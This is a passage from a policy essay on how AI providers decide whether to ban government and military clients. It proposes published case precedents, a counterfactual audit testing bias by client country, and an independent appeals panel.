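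Publishing borderline decisions would help more. OpenAI says its decisions on national security work will build up "case law", but it plans to share those precedents only within the company and tell the public only about resulting changes to the principles. Common law makes judgments more uniform because lawyers on both sides can read earlier rulings and argue from them. A provider could publish a short account of each hard case, with the client's name removed, that gives the facts, the rule and the reason for the outcome. Operators would learn something about where the line is, but not how the provider detects them. The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing decisions about military contracts, where even a vague description might reveal an operation.

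An outside auditor could test whether the client's identity affects decisions. The auditor would take real case files, change only the client's country, and give the different versions to different reviewers. Suppose reviewers ban 60 of 100 accounts when the client is Chinese and 40 of 100 when the client is American. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The provider could still defend part of the gap by pointing to real differences in oversight, but it would have to acknowledge that it treats the clients differently and give its reasons.

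OpenAI's principles favor oversight by legislators, courts and auditors of the agencies that use its models, and suggest audit logs for risky deployments. OpenAI can more easily support an audit of the government than submit its own bans to one. To accept an audit of its own decisions, Anthropic would have to give up some of the discretion that its contract provision reserves for "Anthropic's judgment". AFPI's argument about accountable officials applies to private suppliers and would apply equally to a private audit body that restricted lawful military work, but not to an audit by Congress.

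Appeals need changing as well. OpenAI reviews appeals against its own decisions to close accounts. An independent panel would give a wrongly banned agency a better hearing, and its rulings could apply to every provider that joined. The panel should also hear from people who aren't customers. Someone on a watch list that a vendor built with Claude or ChatGPT can't appeal a decision to let the vendor keep using the model.
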